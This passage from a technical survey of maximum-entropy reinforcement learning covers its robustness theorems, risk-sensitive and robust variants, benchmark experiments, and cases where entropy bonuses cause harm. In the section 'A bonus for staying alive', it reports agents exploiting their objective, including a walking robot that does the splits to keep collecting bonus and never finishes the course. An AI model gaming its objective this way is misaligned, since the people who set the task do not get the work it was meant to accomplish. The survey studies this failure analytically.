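$$-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{-\theta V(s')}\bigr]=\min_{P'}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[V(s')]+\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)\Bigr\}.$$

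The parameter θ sets the aversion to risk. The right-hand side describes an adversary who may choose any next-state distribution P′ but incurs a penalty for moving away from P. This is the same conjugate relation that turned policy entropy into a reward adversary, applied to next states instead of actions.

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove that the correspondence extends to many steps. An agent that applies the exponential average at every transition has the same value function as one that plays against the penalized adversary. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) connects an exponential objective to a min-max problem and to robustness to environmental perturbations.

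Suppose a risky action leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 or one worth 0, and a steady action always leads to a state worth 0.9. The averages are 1 and 0.9, so a MaxEnt agent at α = 1 takes the risky action with probability 0.525. At θ = 1, the exponential average of the risky action is 0.566, which is less than 0.9, so the risk-sensitive agent always takes the steady action. The adversary's best reply to the risky action lowers the chance of the good outcome from 0.5 to 0.119.

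Zhang and colleagues show that a deterministic policy is optimal in this game. The protection comes from choosing actions whose outcomes are less vulnerable, and randomizing adds no further protection.

The exponential objective can also change a controller's gain. In a one-step linear problem, let the next state be x + u plus noise with variance 1, and let the cost be ½u² plus half the square of the next state. The ordinary controller has a gain of 0.5, with or without an entropy bonus. At θ = ½, the exponential objective doubles the weight on the average next state, which raises the gain to 0.667.

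The KL divergence here runs from the altered kernel to the original. The lower bound that still holds from Eysenbach and Levine's proof uses the opposite direction, so a blocked transition can make it useless. In the risk-sensitive direction, blocking a transition that had probability ½ requires a divergence of only 0.693. The adversary still can't create transitions that were impossible in training, so it can't block one that was certain, because the agent would have nowhere else to go.

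### Algorithms with an explicit worst case

Some algorithms keep the entropy term and add an adversary over dynamics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method that penalizes the KL divergence from the previous policy. To estimate an action's value, the agent computes the next state under three versions of the simulator, such as three pole lengths in a balancing task, and uses the lowest resulting value.

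Mankowitz and colleagues tested on versions of the tasks that the agents had not seen in training. In all nine simulated control tasks, the robust agent, which was trained for the worst case, scored higher than the agent with only the KL penalty. The robust agent had more information, since it saw next states from the altered simulators. To check whether this explained its advantage, they trained the KL-only agent for three times as many episodes in two of the tasks, but the extra training didn't help. They also trained it directly on all three training versions, and it still did worse than the robust agent. However, robustness depended on choosing suitable training versions. In a pendulum task, performance improved as the longest arm in the training set approached the lengths used in the test.

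A more recent method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used MaxEnt algorithm in which one neural network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, chooses actions. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, let the adversary pick any next-state distribution within a KL divergence δ of the original, separately for each state and action. The critic then replaces the average value of the next state with

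$$\max_{b\ge0}\Bigl\{-b\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{-V(s')/b}\bigr]-b\delta\Bigr\}.$$

This is the exponential average again, with b in place of 1/θ. The algorithm sets b according to the limit δ, so risk aversion varies between states and actions. The formula needs only samples from the original kernel. Cui and colleagues learn from a fixed dataset, so they train a generative model to supply those samples.

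The method was tested against plain SAC in five control tasks. The headline result, a reward 9.8 times as high as SAC's, comes from a lunar lander whose engines lost 30% of their power. Such a ratio can be large simply because the baseline's reward is close to zero. In a simulated running task with altered joint damping, the robust agent's reward stayed above 6,300 while SAC's fell below 5,950, a gap of about 6%. Training took up to 2.6 times as long as for SAC.

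The adversary has a separate limit for each action, so randomizing offers no protection against it. The robustness to dynamics therefore comes from the critic. The worst-case guarantee also applies to reward and entropy combined, so a guarantee about return alone requires subtracting the largest possible entropy bonus, which is α log |A|/(1 − γ) when the number of actions is finite. Cui and colleagues prove convergence only for finite action sets, although their experiments use continuous actions.

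Finding an exact worst case takes a lot of computation, and *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* describes the field's main tension as rigor versus scalability. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) develops a method for continuous states and actions that handles four families of uncertainty about transitions.

*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) takes the worst case over a collection of learned models and, like Mankowitz and colleagues, penalizes departures from the previous policy. The paper proves that repeated updates converge to an optimal policy for the robust problem without the penalty. If one action remains better than another under the worst-case dynamics, the ratio of the better action's probability to the other's grows without limit. The penalty keeps each update small,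 but the final policy doesn't need to be random.

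## What experiments with perturbed tasks show

The proofs give no useful guarantee against a new wall, but MaxEnt agents might still cope with one. Eysenbach and Levine tested this in simulations published in 2021 and 2022, and MaxEnt agents did well in all of them. Ashlag and colleagues later ran a modified version of one of the tasks. In their tests, policy entropy helped against small scattered obstacles but did much worse than state entropy when a wall blocked the main route.

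### Changed body masses

Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated walking, running and hopping robots with normal body masses, then tested them with different ones. They compared MaxEnt RL with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, and with two methods that Tessler, Efroni and Mannor designed for robustness in 2019. Both train the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. In PR-MDP the adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action with its own, and in NR-MDP it adds a disturbance to every action.

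The experiments used five random seeds for training and 30 test episodes for each trained policy. At a high temperature, MaxEnt RL did about as well as the two robust methods or better, without needing an adversary.

The MaxEnt agents used SAC, which is newer than the DDPG algorithm underlying the two competing methods, so the algorithm rather than the entropy bonus could explain the result. To check this, Eysenbach and Levine tested the competing methods with larger networks, a second critic, or five times as much exploration noise. These changes generally made little difference, though the second critic tended to hurt performance. On the hopping robot, however, PR-MDP with larger networks performed best at high masses. Eysenbach and Levine also ran SAC at a temperature of 0.0001, a more direct control because only the temperature changes. They conclude that robustness appears only at relatively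 high temperatures.

### Obstacles, shoves and a moved hole

In the pusher task, a robot arm slides a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on an empty table and then placed an obstacle between the puck and the goal. The MaxEnt agent often steered the puck around the obstacle, while the standard agent almost always hit it. In the main text they name TD3, a different algorithm, as the standard baseline, but in the appendix they write that they used the same SAC code for both agents, with a temperature of 0.01 for MaxEnt RL and 0.00001 for standard RL. If the appendix is right, the agents differ only in the entropy bonus.

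In another task, a robot arm presses a button on a box. The main text describes moving the box toward or away from the robot, but according to the appendix, the agent's observations were altered so that the button appeared to be somewhere else. The MaxEnt agent again did better, but neither of the paper's theorems covers errors in what the agent observes.

A simpler way to get random behaviour is to add noise to a deterministic policy. One experiment compared this with MaxEnt training in a navigation task where the agent has to cross a plane while avoiding penalized regions. The MaxEnt agent acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly later on. When a new L-shaped obstacle appeared, it often found a way around, while the standard agent always collided. Adding Gaussian noise to the standard agent's actions also got it past the obstacle, but pushed it into the penalized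 regions. MaxEnt training had the advantage in this task because it put the randomness where mistakes carried little penalty.

Eysenbach and Levine also shoved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into the episode, and averaged 100 episodes for each size of shove. Agents at every temperature did well without a shove, but only the agent with the highest temperature withstood the larger ones. They take this as support for their claim that temperature determines the size of the robust set. The result shows that temperature mattered in this task, but it isn't evidence about the size of the set because they didn't calculate how much budget a shove requires.

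The peg-insertion test comes closest to the worst case in the theorems. After training, a search algorithm called CMA-ES searched for the hole position at which each policy did worst. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only a little. When it moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the MaxEnt agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The search covered only hole positions and may have missed the worst one, so the measured success rates could be too high.

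### A reward test that repeats the training objective

To test robustness to reward errors, Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four standard control tasks, with five seeds each. They compared MaxEnt RL with an ordinary policy-gradient method and with fictitious play, in which an adversary picks the reward for each update. They scored every policy under the worst-case reward, r − log π. MaxEnt RL and ordinary RL both achieved high returns under the original reward, but only MaxEnt RL did well under the worst-case reward.

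This outcome follows almost by definition. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the score is the MaxEnt objective at α = 1, and MaxEnt RL, unlike ordinary RL, trains on an objective of this form. However, the agents trained at α = 0.2, for which the matching worst-case reward would be r − 0.2 log π. Unless the experimenters also rescaled the rewards, entropy has five times the weight in their score that it had in training.

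With continuous actions, the entropy term can dominate the score. Reducing the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy by a factor of 100 lowers its entropy by 4.6 nats for each action dimension, so a simulated walker with six action dimensions would lose about 27,600 points over 1,000 steps. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robust methods, lists an expert's return on this task as 4,592. A precise policy that does the task very well can therefore get a very low score. The test confirms that MaxEnt training raises the MaxEnt objective, but it doesn't show how the agent would do if a designer had made an ordinary mistake in the reward.

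### Scattered obstacles and long walls

Ashlag and colleagues compared agents trained with no entropy bonus, with a policy entropy bonus, and with a state entropy bonus plus a small policy entropy bonus. For each bonus, they used the largest coefficient that reduced the return in the original task by less than 5%. They trained each kind of agent with 25 seeds and tested every policy for 200 episodes.

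Their grid task, built in MiniGrid, is an empty 8-by-8 grid that the agent crosses from the top left to the bottom right. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. At test time they made one of three changes:

- **Long wall:** When a vertical wall six cells long blocked part of the grid, state entropy did much better than either policy entropy or no bonus.
- **Scattered obstacles:** With seven randomly placed blocks, agents without a bonus did poorly. Both kinds of entropy helped, and policy entropy had a slight edge.
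- **Moved goal:** When the goal moved to a random cell, policy entropy helped and state entropy helped more, especially if the new goal was far from the old one.

They plotted success against episode length, so these comparisons don't depend on a single time limit.

Knowing several routes can't fully explain how a random agent copes with scattered obstacles, although that is the usual explanation. On a grid of 64 open cells, a shortest route crosses 13 cells between the start and the goal, and adding seven random blocks leaves it clear only 17% of the time. Choosing among the shortest routes at random gives the same average, because each is equally likely to be clear. Policy entropy therefore probably helps by getting the agent around a block after it bumps into one. A deterministic policy without memory repeats the same failed move, while a random one eventually steps aside. Getting around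 a long wall takes several such steps in a row, and an agent that leaves its preferred course one time in ten will do so three times in a row only once in a thousand attempts.

When the goal is moved, each shortest route passes through 14 of the 63 cells where it might now be, so an agent that keeps to shortest routes finds it on its first crossing 22% of the time on average, whether or not it varies its route. Varying the route improves the worst case, since a fixed route misses most cells, but this test measures the average. The extra benefit of state entropy probably comes from longer routes, or from exploring further after the agent passes the old goal.

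The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy, so Ashlag and colleagues used the pusher task to check which of the two made them robust. They took a policy trained with both and trained it for two million more steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy dropped considerably, but its return, state entropy and robustness stayed about the same. Training without policy entropy from the start was unstable. In this task, policy entropy seems to have helped the agent learn, while state entropy accounted for most of the robustness.

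### Why the two pusher experiments disagree

Ashlag and colleagues also placed an obstacle in the pusher task, and found that state entropy was substantially more robust than policy entropy. In their illustration, agents with policy entropy fail in much the same way as agents with no bonus. Eysenbach and Levine had used the same task to show that policy entropy works. The set-ups differ in several ways:

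| | 2021–2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | SAC | PPO with a recurrent network |
| Policy-entropy coefficient | 0.01, against 0.00001 for standard RL | Largest that cost under 5% of return |
| Centres of the three blocks | (0.32, −0.20), (0.35, −0.23), (0.38, −0.26) | (0.52, −0.24), (0.55, −0.21), (0.58, −0.18) |
| Test episodes | 100 episodes of 100 steps | 200 episodes of 100 steps |

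PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent experience. Its usual implementations include the entropy of each action choice in the training loss but don't count future entropy in the value of a state, so the agent has no incentive to seek states where it can act freely later. SAC does count future entropy, as the full MaxEnt objective requires. Common PPO implementations also use the same amount of action noise in every state, whereas SAC can vary it. If the 2025 agents kept these defaults, they lacked the feature that had worked best in the navigation task.

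The limit on lost return may matter too. Eysenbach and Levine set no such limit for the pusher, so their agent may have had more freedom to spread out. Temperatures are also hard to compare between algorithms that scale rewards and apply the bonus differently.

The obstacles were also in different places. In both experiments, three blocks 3 cm wide form a diagonal line, but the two lines are at right angles and their midpoints are 20 cm apart. Both groups describe their line as lying roughly along the perpendicular bisector between the puck and the goal. Both descriptions can't be true for the same puck and goal positions, so the starting position or the goal must have differed as well. One obstacle could have been easier to avoid than the other.

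Neither group tested these explanations. Running SAC and PPO against both obstacles, with entropy coefficients that reduce the original return by the same share, could test them. Until then, the 2025 result shows that policy entropy can fail with PPO in this task, but not that it fails with every algorithm.

### How many rollouts state entropy needs

State entropy is harder to measure than policy entropy. An agent can calculate policy entropy from its own action probabilities, but it has to estimate state entropy from rollouts (sample runs of the policy). Ashlag and colleagues do this by measuring how far each visited state is from its nearest neighbours in the sample. The agent earns a larger bonus for states farther from their neighbours.

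In the pusher task, the researchers kept the total at 32 rollouts per update and varied how many went into each entropy estimate, tuning the temperature separately each time. With four rollouts per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. The researchers write that it can do worse, but they cite a confidence band that includes the other method's average, which shows only that the difference was unclear. Return in the original task barely changed, so a designer wouldn't notice the loss of robustness without testing for it.

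They offer two explanations, one of them statistical. With n rollouts and a D-dimensional state, the error in the state-entropy estimate shrinks as n^(−1/D), while errors in the return and policy entropy shrink as n^(−1/2). For the pusher's full 23-dimensional state, going from 4 to 32 rollouts would reduce the state-entropy error by only 9%, compared with 65% for the return. But in this experiment they measured entropy over the puck's two coordinates alone. With D = 2 the two rates are the same, so this can't explain the result here.

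The other explanation is that estimating entropy from single rollouts can reward one long route over a mix of short ones. Suppose an agent can take either of two six-cell routes or a nine-cell detour, and the three routes share no cells. Over many rollouts, alternating between the short routes spreads visits over 12 cells, for an entropy of log 12, or 2.48 nats, while the detour gives only log 9, or 2.20. But a single rollout can include only one short route, which gives log 6, or 1.79, so the detour scores highest. An agent trained on this estimate therefore learns to take the detour every time. Its measured entropy goes up, but an obstacle on the detour would block the only route it has learned to take.

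With enough rollouts, Ashlag and colleagues found that robustness in the pusher task improved as they raised the state-entropy temperature, and then levelled off.

### Robustness without random actions

An entropy bonus can also help when the agent doesn't act randomly at test time. Massiani and colleagues trained agents at several temperatures on a pendulum and a hopping robot. They tested each agent by having it always choose its most likely action, to which they added uniform noise. Over 100 episodes per temperature, agents trained at higher temperatures avoided forbidden states more often but earned lower returns. Since the policies themselves were no longer random, the training must have led them to choose safer actions. The agents stayed away from valuable states where many available actions would lead to failure.

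Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues removed the bonus even earlier. They trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, with ten agents for each of five initial entropy coefficients. The coefficient fell to zero a quarter of the way through training, so every agent trained on the ordinary objective from then on. The researchers then added noise to the observations and measured how much each agent's cost rose relative to its cost without noise.

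In the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, agents that started with more entropy were generally more robust. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, which describes unstable waves, robustness improved up to an intermediate coefficient and then got worse. The theorems can't explain these gains, because the final policies maximize plain return. The experimenters suggest that early entropy guides training toward smoother policies. The more robust agents did tend to have smaller network weights, which limit how sharply the output can change with the input. This is a correlation across 50 agents per system, and the experimenters didn't test whether reducing the weights directly would have the same effect.

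### How the tests relate to the theorems' sets

None of the dynamics experiments tested whether a perturbation belonged to a theorem's robust set, and most of the perturbations would lie outside it. The theorem on dynamics does not cover deterministic simulators with continuous states, such as the one used for the pusher and the walking robots. It also does not cover the pusher's negative rewards. Chen and colleagues list pusher returns from −146 for a random policy to −24 for a trained one. Eysenbach and Levine used the standard pusher task, without the pessimistic reward that their theorem requires.

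The grid experiments don't fit the state-entropy theorem on dynamics any better. A new wall can block cells that the agent visited in training, and a single such cell makes the required budget infinite. Even with a finite budget, the guarantee would be zero because most of the grid has zero reward.

The moved goal changes only the reward, so one can calculate the guarantee given by the state-entropy theorem on rewards. An agent that takes only shortest routes, and spreads its visits over them as evenly as possible, reaches the goal once every 15 steps, for an average reward of 0.067 per step. Moving the goal cuts the reward in one of the 64 cells by 1 and raises it in another by 1. Subtracting the entropy term and the required budget leaves a guaranteed average reward of at most about −0.06 at any temperature. The reward is never below zero, so this guarantee is uninformative, although state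 entropy clearly helped in the experiment.

The experiments therefore show that entropy can help with particular perturbations that the proofs don't cover, but they can't show that the sets in the proofs are large or that the bounds are tight.

### Soft actor-critic in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks mostly include SAC as a baseline rather than as a robust method. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) provides tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and dynamics, and distinguishes random disturbances from harder ones that an adversary chooses. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 perturbations, such as altered gravity, body shape and motor strength. They trained each algorithm with five seeds and ran 20 episodes per condition. Their six standard algorithms include SAC with an automatically adjusted temperature and PPO with no entropy bonus.

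The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest perturbations and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a strong one. SAC with domain randomization performed best under changed dynamics, in most cases with physical parameters varied by up to 10% in training. Since it also used an entropy bonus, its result shows that training on varied dynamics can add robustness beyond what SAC already has.

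The benchmark provides less evidence about entropy itself. SAC-type algorithms generally did better on walking and running tasks, while PPO-type algorithms did better in a maze and a car race. PPO had no entropy bonus here, but it also used smaller networks on most tasks, trained for twice as many steps and didn't reuse old experience. Any of these could explain the difference in performance. The scores are also averages over perturbations, not worst cases.

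Smaller comparisons give mixed results. In a noisy cart-and-pole balancing task, Cui and colleagues found that their robust version of SAC improved on both plain SAC and DDPG by more than 75% at the two higher noise levels. DDPG has no entropy bonus, so the bonus in plain SAC gave little protection here. All three algorithms learned from fixed datasets, which may have limited the bonus's effect. Robust training doesn't always help either. In the lunar lander task, the robust algorithm RFQI did worse than its non-robust counterpart.

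*RE-SAC* (2026) proposes an ensemble version of SAC for controlling bus fleets and compares it with three other algorithms on simulated robots with altered mass, inertia and joint damping. Over 240 training runs, plain SAC had an average rank of 2.42 out of four, slightly better than the new method's 2.67. However, the new method won four of the 12 comparisons, while SAC won two. An algorithm called BAC ranked best overall.

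*Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a test in which the friction in a simulated running task rose to 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times its original value after 300,000 training steps. At the highest setting, plain SAC became unstable and never regained its earlier return. A version that also penalized relative entropy (KL divergence) lost less return and recovered faster. Because the agents kept learning after the change, this test measures how well they adapt, whereas the theorems concern a policy that stays fixed.

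## When the entropy bonus makes outcomes worse

An agent trained with an entropy bonus can do worse than one trained without it, even when the reward and environment are the same as in training. A softmax policy gives some probability to every action, however harmful. The bonus also makes the agent prefer states where it can vary its actions freely, whether or not those states are good. This preference helps the agent avoid danger in some tasks but prevents it from completing others.

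### The price of never ruling an action out

Suppose an agent can take a normal action or a harmful one at every step, and the harmful action's long-run value is 5 lower. An optimal agent without the entropy bonus would never take the harmful action. At α = 1, the softmax policy takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067, so the chance of taking it at least once over 1,000 steps is 0.9988.

The policy keeps the harmful action because entropy rises steeply near zero probability. The derivative of −p log p is −log p − 1, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Giving the action a small enough probability therefore always adds more to the entropy bonus than it subtracts from the expected reward. In this example, ruling out the harmful action would lower the agent's objective by only 0.0067 per step.

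A lower temperature and a wider gap in value have the same effect, because only their ratio matters:

| Temperature α | Value gap | Chance per step | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.076 | Above 0.9999 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9988 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.000045 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.000002 |

To keep the chance of harm over T steps below δ, the gap must be about α log(T/δ). At α = 1, limiting that chance to 1% requires a gap of 11.5 over 1,000 steps and 18.4 over a million steps. The required gap grows slowly, so a designer can usually achieve it by increasing the penalty, if the reward penalizes the harm at all.

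The designer could also have the trained agent always take its most likely action, which removes this risk. However, the designer then has to recalculate the reward guarantee for the new policy. In the bandit at α = 1, the guarantee falls from 1.620 to 1.307.

### Long texts and large vocabularies

With n harmful actions instead of one, the required gap becomes α log(nT/δ). For a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and there are over 150,000 possible tokens. If one token is right and the other 152,063 each have a value 20 lower, then at α = 1 the model picks a wrong token 0.03% of the time. The chance of at least one error is then 27% in 1,000 tokens and 92% in 8,192.

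Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, give this argument for why entropy bonuses often fail in language models. They used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the bonus size and the limit on answer length. On competition mathematics, mild bonuses helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus hurt at limits of 4,096 or more. In an arithmetic puzzle, the largest bonus reduced accuracy by 30.0 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, from 64.12% to almost zero. The larger loss at the longer limit fits their argument, but the loss at 32 tokens suggests that slow accumulation isn't the whole explanation.

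Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, attribute the problem to the derivative described above. In a model with 152,064 tokens, they found that fewer than five tokens on average had a probability above one in a million. The derivative is large for all the other tokens, and the researchers sum its magnitude over the whole vocabulary and every step of an answer. They note that this sum is only a diagnostic, because it leaves out how the network's outputs determine the probabilities. With a softmax, including that dependence multiplies each token's term by its probability. A token with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore has a gradient contribution of about 10⁻⁹, so the sum greatly overstates the effect on rare tokens.

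An entropy bonus may make a language model worse because flattening the distribution over its large vocabulary earns a very large bonus. An even choice among three sensible tokens has an entropy of 1.1 nats, while an even choice over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens has 11.9. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training with a plain bonus produced a nearly uniform distribution, with many meaningless tokens near the top. The right coefficient is also hard to predict. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the AI company Mistral's reasoning models, reports that with the same coefficient, a model's entropy fell during training on mathematics alone but rose excessively during training on mathematics and code.

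Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reward entropy only among the model's most probable tokens, such as the top two. They report that this did better than both plain PPO and the ordinary entropy bonus.

### The average of the worst outcomes

A policy with a high average return can still do very badly in rare episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this by averaging the return over the worst fraction β of episodes, such as the worst 5%. Ashlag and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that for any temperature, any β between 0 and 1 and any amount M, there is a task in which entropy regularization lowers CVaR by M.

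The proof uses a task with two branches. The safe branch always gives a return of R. The risky branch gives a very low return with probability p and a high one otherwise, and its average return is slightly below R. An ordinary agent always takes the safe branch. An entropy-regularized agent takes each branch about half the time, because their average returns are almost equal.

For example, let α = 1 and let the safe branch return 1. The risky branch returns −99 with probability 0.02 and 3.03 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. The ordinary agent gets 1 in every episode, so its CVaR is 1. The softmax agent takes the risky branch with probability 0.4975 and gets −99 in 0.995% of episodes. Its average return is 0.995, almost the same as the ordinary agent's, but its average over the worst 5% of episodes is −18.9.

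The disaster can be made as bad as one likes without changing the policy. If it pays −999 and the good outcome pays 21.4, the average of the risky branch is still 0.99, but the softmax agent's CVaR falls to −198. (The printed proof omits an upper limit on p that one of its steps needs, but a suitable p always exists.)

In this theorem, the task is chosen after the temperature. In the example with a disaster of −99, lowering the temperature to 0.001 brings CVaR back to 0.998, but one could then build another task for that temperature with an even smaller difference between the branches. The theorem therefore shows that no temperature is safe for every task, but it doesn't show that entropy worsens CVaR in a typical task.

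Entropy can also improve CVaR in a nearly identical task. If the good outcome gives a reward of 3.05, the risky branch averages 1.01 and becomes slightly better than the safe one. The ordinary agent now always takes the risky branch and has a CVaR of −37.8. The softmax agent still divides its choices almost evenly and has a CVaR of −19.1. Neither agent accounts for the spread of returns, so small differences in the averages determine which one has the worse CVaR. Protecting against bad luck requires an objective that includes the spread, such as the exponential average used in risk-sensitive control.

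### Tasks that need precise actions

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies tasks where only a narrow range of actions works. In its smallest example, an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, the agent chooses again and gets a reward of 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero, or −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever it does.

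The best plan is to enter the good state and then pick a number close to zero. But at α = 1, the good state has a lower value than the bad state under the MaxEnt objective. The agent can use only a tenth of the range in the good state, so its entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats, lower there, while the reward is only 2 higher. After discounting, the values are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one.

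The exact softmax policy enters the bad state with probability 0.574. SAC did worse in the experiment, with almost all its episodes ending in the bad state. Its policy was a bell curve, so it had to center on one side or the other. PPO, which had no entropy bonus, learned the correct behavior.

At temperatures below 0.87, the good state has the higher value, so α = 0.2 would solve this particular problem. Zhang and colleagues show that for any other temperature, changing the rewards brings the problem back.

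The proof of a general version inserts a new state between a chosen state and each of its successors. In the new state, one range of actions continues the original task and another ends the episode. Adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending can steer the MaxEnt policy in the chosen state toward bad actions without changing the truly optimal policy. Doing this in every state can make the MaxEnt policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task.

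The theorem that any action distribution can be produced in this way is too strong. Two actions with the same reward and the same next states always have the same value, so no states inserted after them can make the policy favor one over the other. The inserted states must also be tailored to the temperature, so experiments are needed to measure how often such traps occur.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO on six control tasks, using five seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping. SAC learned quickly with a simplified quadrotor model but failed when it had to set the speed of all four rotors. Restricting each rotor speed to a tenth of its range reduces entropy by 9.2 nats per step, four times as much as in the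 small example.

PPO and SAC differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of entropy. A more direct test used a modified SAC called SAC-AdaEnt. It trains one critic that counts future entropy and another that doesn't, and uses the second wherever the two disagree strongly. The researchers also applied the change to soft Q-learning, another MaxEnt algorithm. The table gives average returns and their standard deviations:

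| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

Removing misleading future entropy raised the average return in both precision tasks with both algorithms. The spreads are wide, though. If they were measured across the five seeds, the SAC improvement is about 1.5 standard errors for the vehicle and about 2 for the quadrotor. Automatically adjusting a single temperature helped in the vehicle task but not in the quadrotor task.

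The same distortion can help during training. In the hopping task, SAC leaned forward even though it estimated that a steadier pose would earn a higher return without the entropy bonus. Leaning was worse at that stage, but it made higher rewards possible, and the agent went on to learn the task. PPO got stuck in front of the wall because its action noise shrank before it had found a way around.

### A bonus for staying alive

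A positive entropy bonus also gives the agent a reason to prolong an episode when it can influence how long the episode lasts. The agent collects the bonus at every step until the episode ends and nothing afterwards.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this reward inflation and demonstrate it on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if that number is at least 0.8. Choosing actions uniformly at random gives an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which adds 0.14 to the reward per step at α = 0.2. The agent therefore gains a net reward of about 0.09 for each step it doesn't finish.

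A uniform policy could finish by accident because it sometimes moves right. An agent next to the finish can avoid this by choosing uniformly among only the actions that move it left, and it still earns a bonus of 0.12, more than the step penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 0.09 per step forever is worth about 9, while walking straight to the finish loses at most 0.2 in reward. SAC made hardly any progress in nine training runs at this fixed temperature. With an automatically adjusted temperature, it eventually succeeded every time but took longer than the two modified versions.

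One of these, SACLite, leaves entropy out of the value estimates but still uses it to keep each action choice random. The other, SACZero, subtracts the average bonus so that the bonus averages zero. Both solved the chain. When the researchers removed the ending, so that the agent stayed at the last position, all three algorithms did equally well.

The side effect also appeared in a robot that receives a reward of up to 300 for walking to the end of a course and loses 100 if it falls. The robot has four motors, so its entropy bonus could reach 2.77 per step at the initial temperature of 1, while walking the whole course within the limit of 1,600 steps earns an average of only 0.19 per step. After two million training steps with SAC, the robot was doing the splits on the ground, which kept the episode going without any walking. The temperature was very small by then, but the robot took a long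 time to unlearn the habit.

With continuous actions, entropy can also be negative, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. The sign depends on the units used for the actions. If the chain's actions ran from −0.1 to 0.1 instead, a uniform choice would have an entropy of −1.61 nats and would reduce the agent's reward by 0.32 per step at α = 0.2.

When the agent controls the number of steps, the plain entropy bonus and the KL penalty from a uniform reference are no longer interchangeable. They differ by a constant at each step, so the total difference depends on how long a policy's episodes last. The KL penalty is never negative, so, unlike the entropy bonus, it can't reward the agent for prolonging the episode. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, note a similar problem in language models, which can increase their total entropy by writing longer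 answers. They divide the bonus by the answer's length to prevent this.

Yu and colleagues also compared the three algorithms on 20 standard control tasks. SAC and SACLite performed about the same on the four walking and running tasks, but SACLite did much better on two robot-arm tasks. Those two tasks never end early, so staying alive can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the changing bonus destabilizes the value estimates or draws the agent away from the task. In six navigation tasks with a limit on safety violations, SACLite met the limit every time, while SAC still exceeded it in two tasks at the end of training.

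Counting future entropy may not be necessary for robustness either. In a navigation task with a new obstacle, SAC had an average return of 9.46 over 500 episodes, and SACLite had 9.68. This is only one task, and the researchers don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

### Penalties that keep an agent away from danger

Massiani and colleagues found a case where an agent's preference for states with more options makes it safer. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. The entropy of a policy that takes only viable actions is at most the logarithm of the number of those actions. If three of four actions are viable beside a cliff, such a policy can get at most 1.10 nats there, compared with 1.39 in the open. At α = 4, this lowers the maximum entropy bonus by 1.15 for each step beside the cliff. An extra step in their grid task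 reduces the reward by 1, so a detour can be worthwhile.

This argument assumes that the agent never takes an action that leads to failure, which a softmax policy can't guarantee. The designer can approximate this constraint by penalizing failure. For finite tasks with deterministic dynamics, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty brings the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen δ and the rest of the policy as close as desired to the policy that satisfies the constraint exactly. If δ is small enough, the policy's most likely action is always safe.

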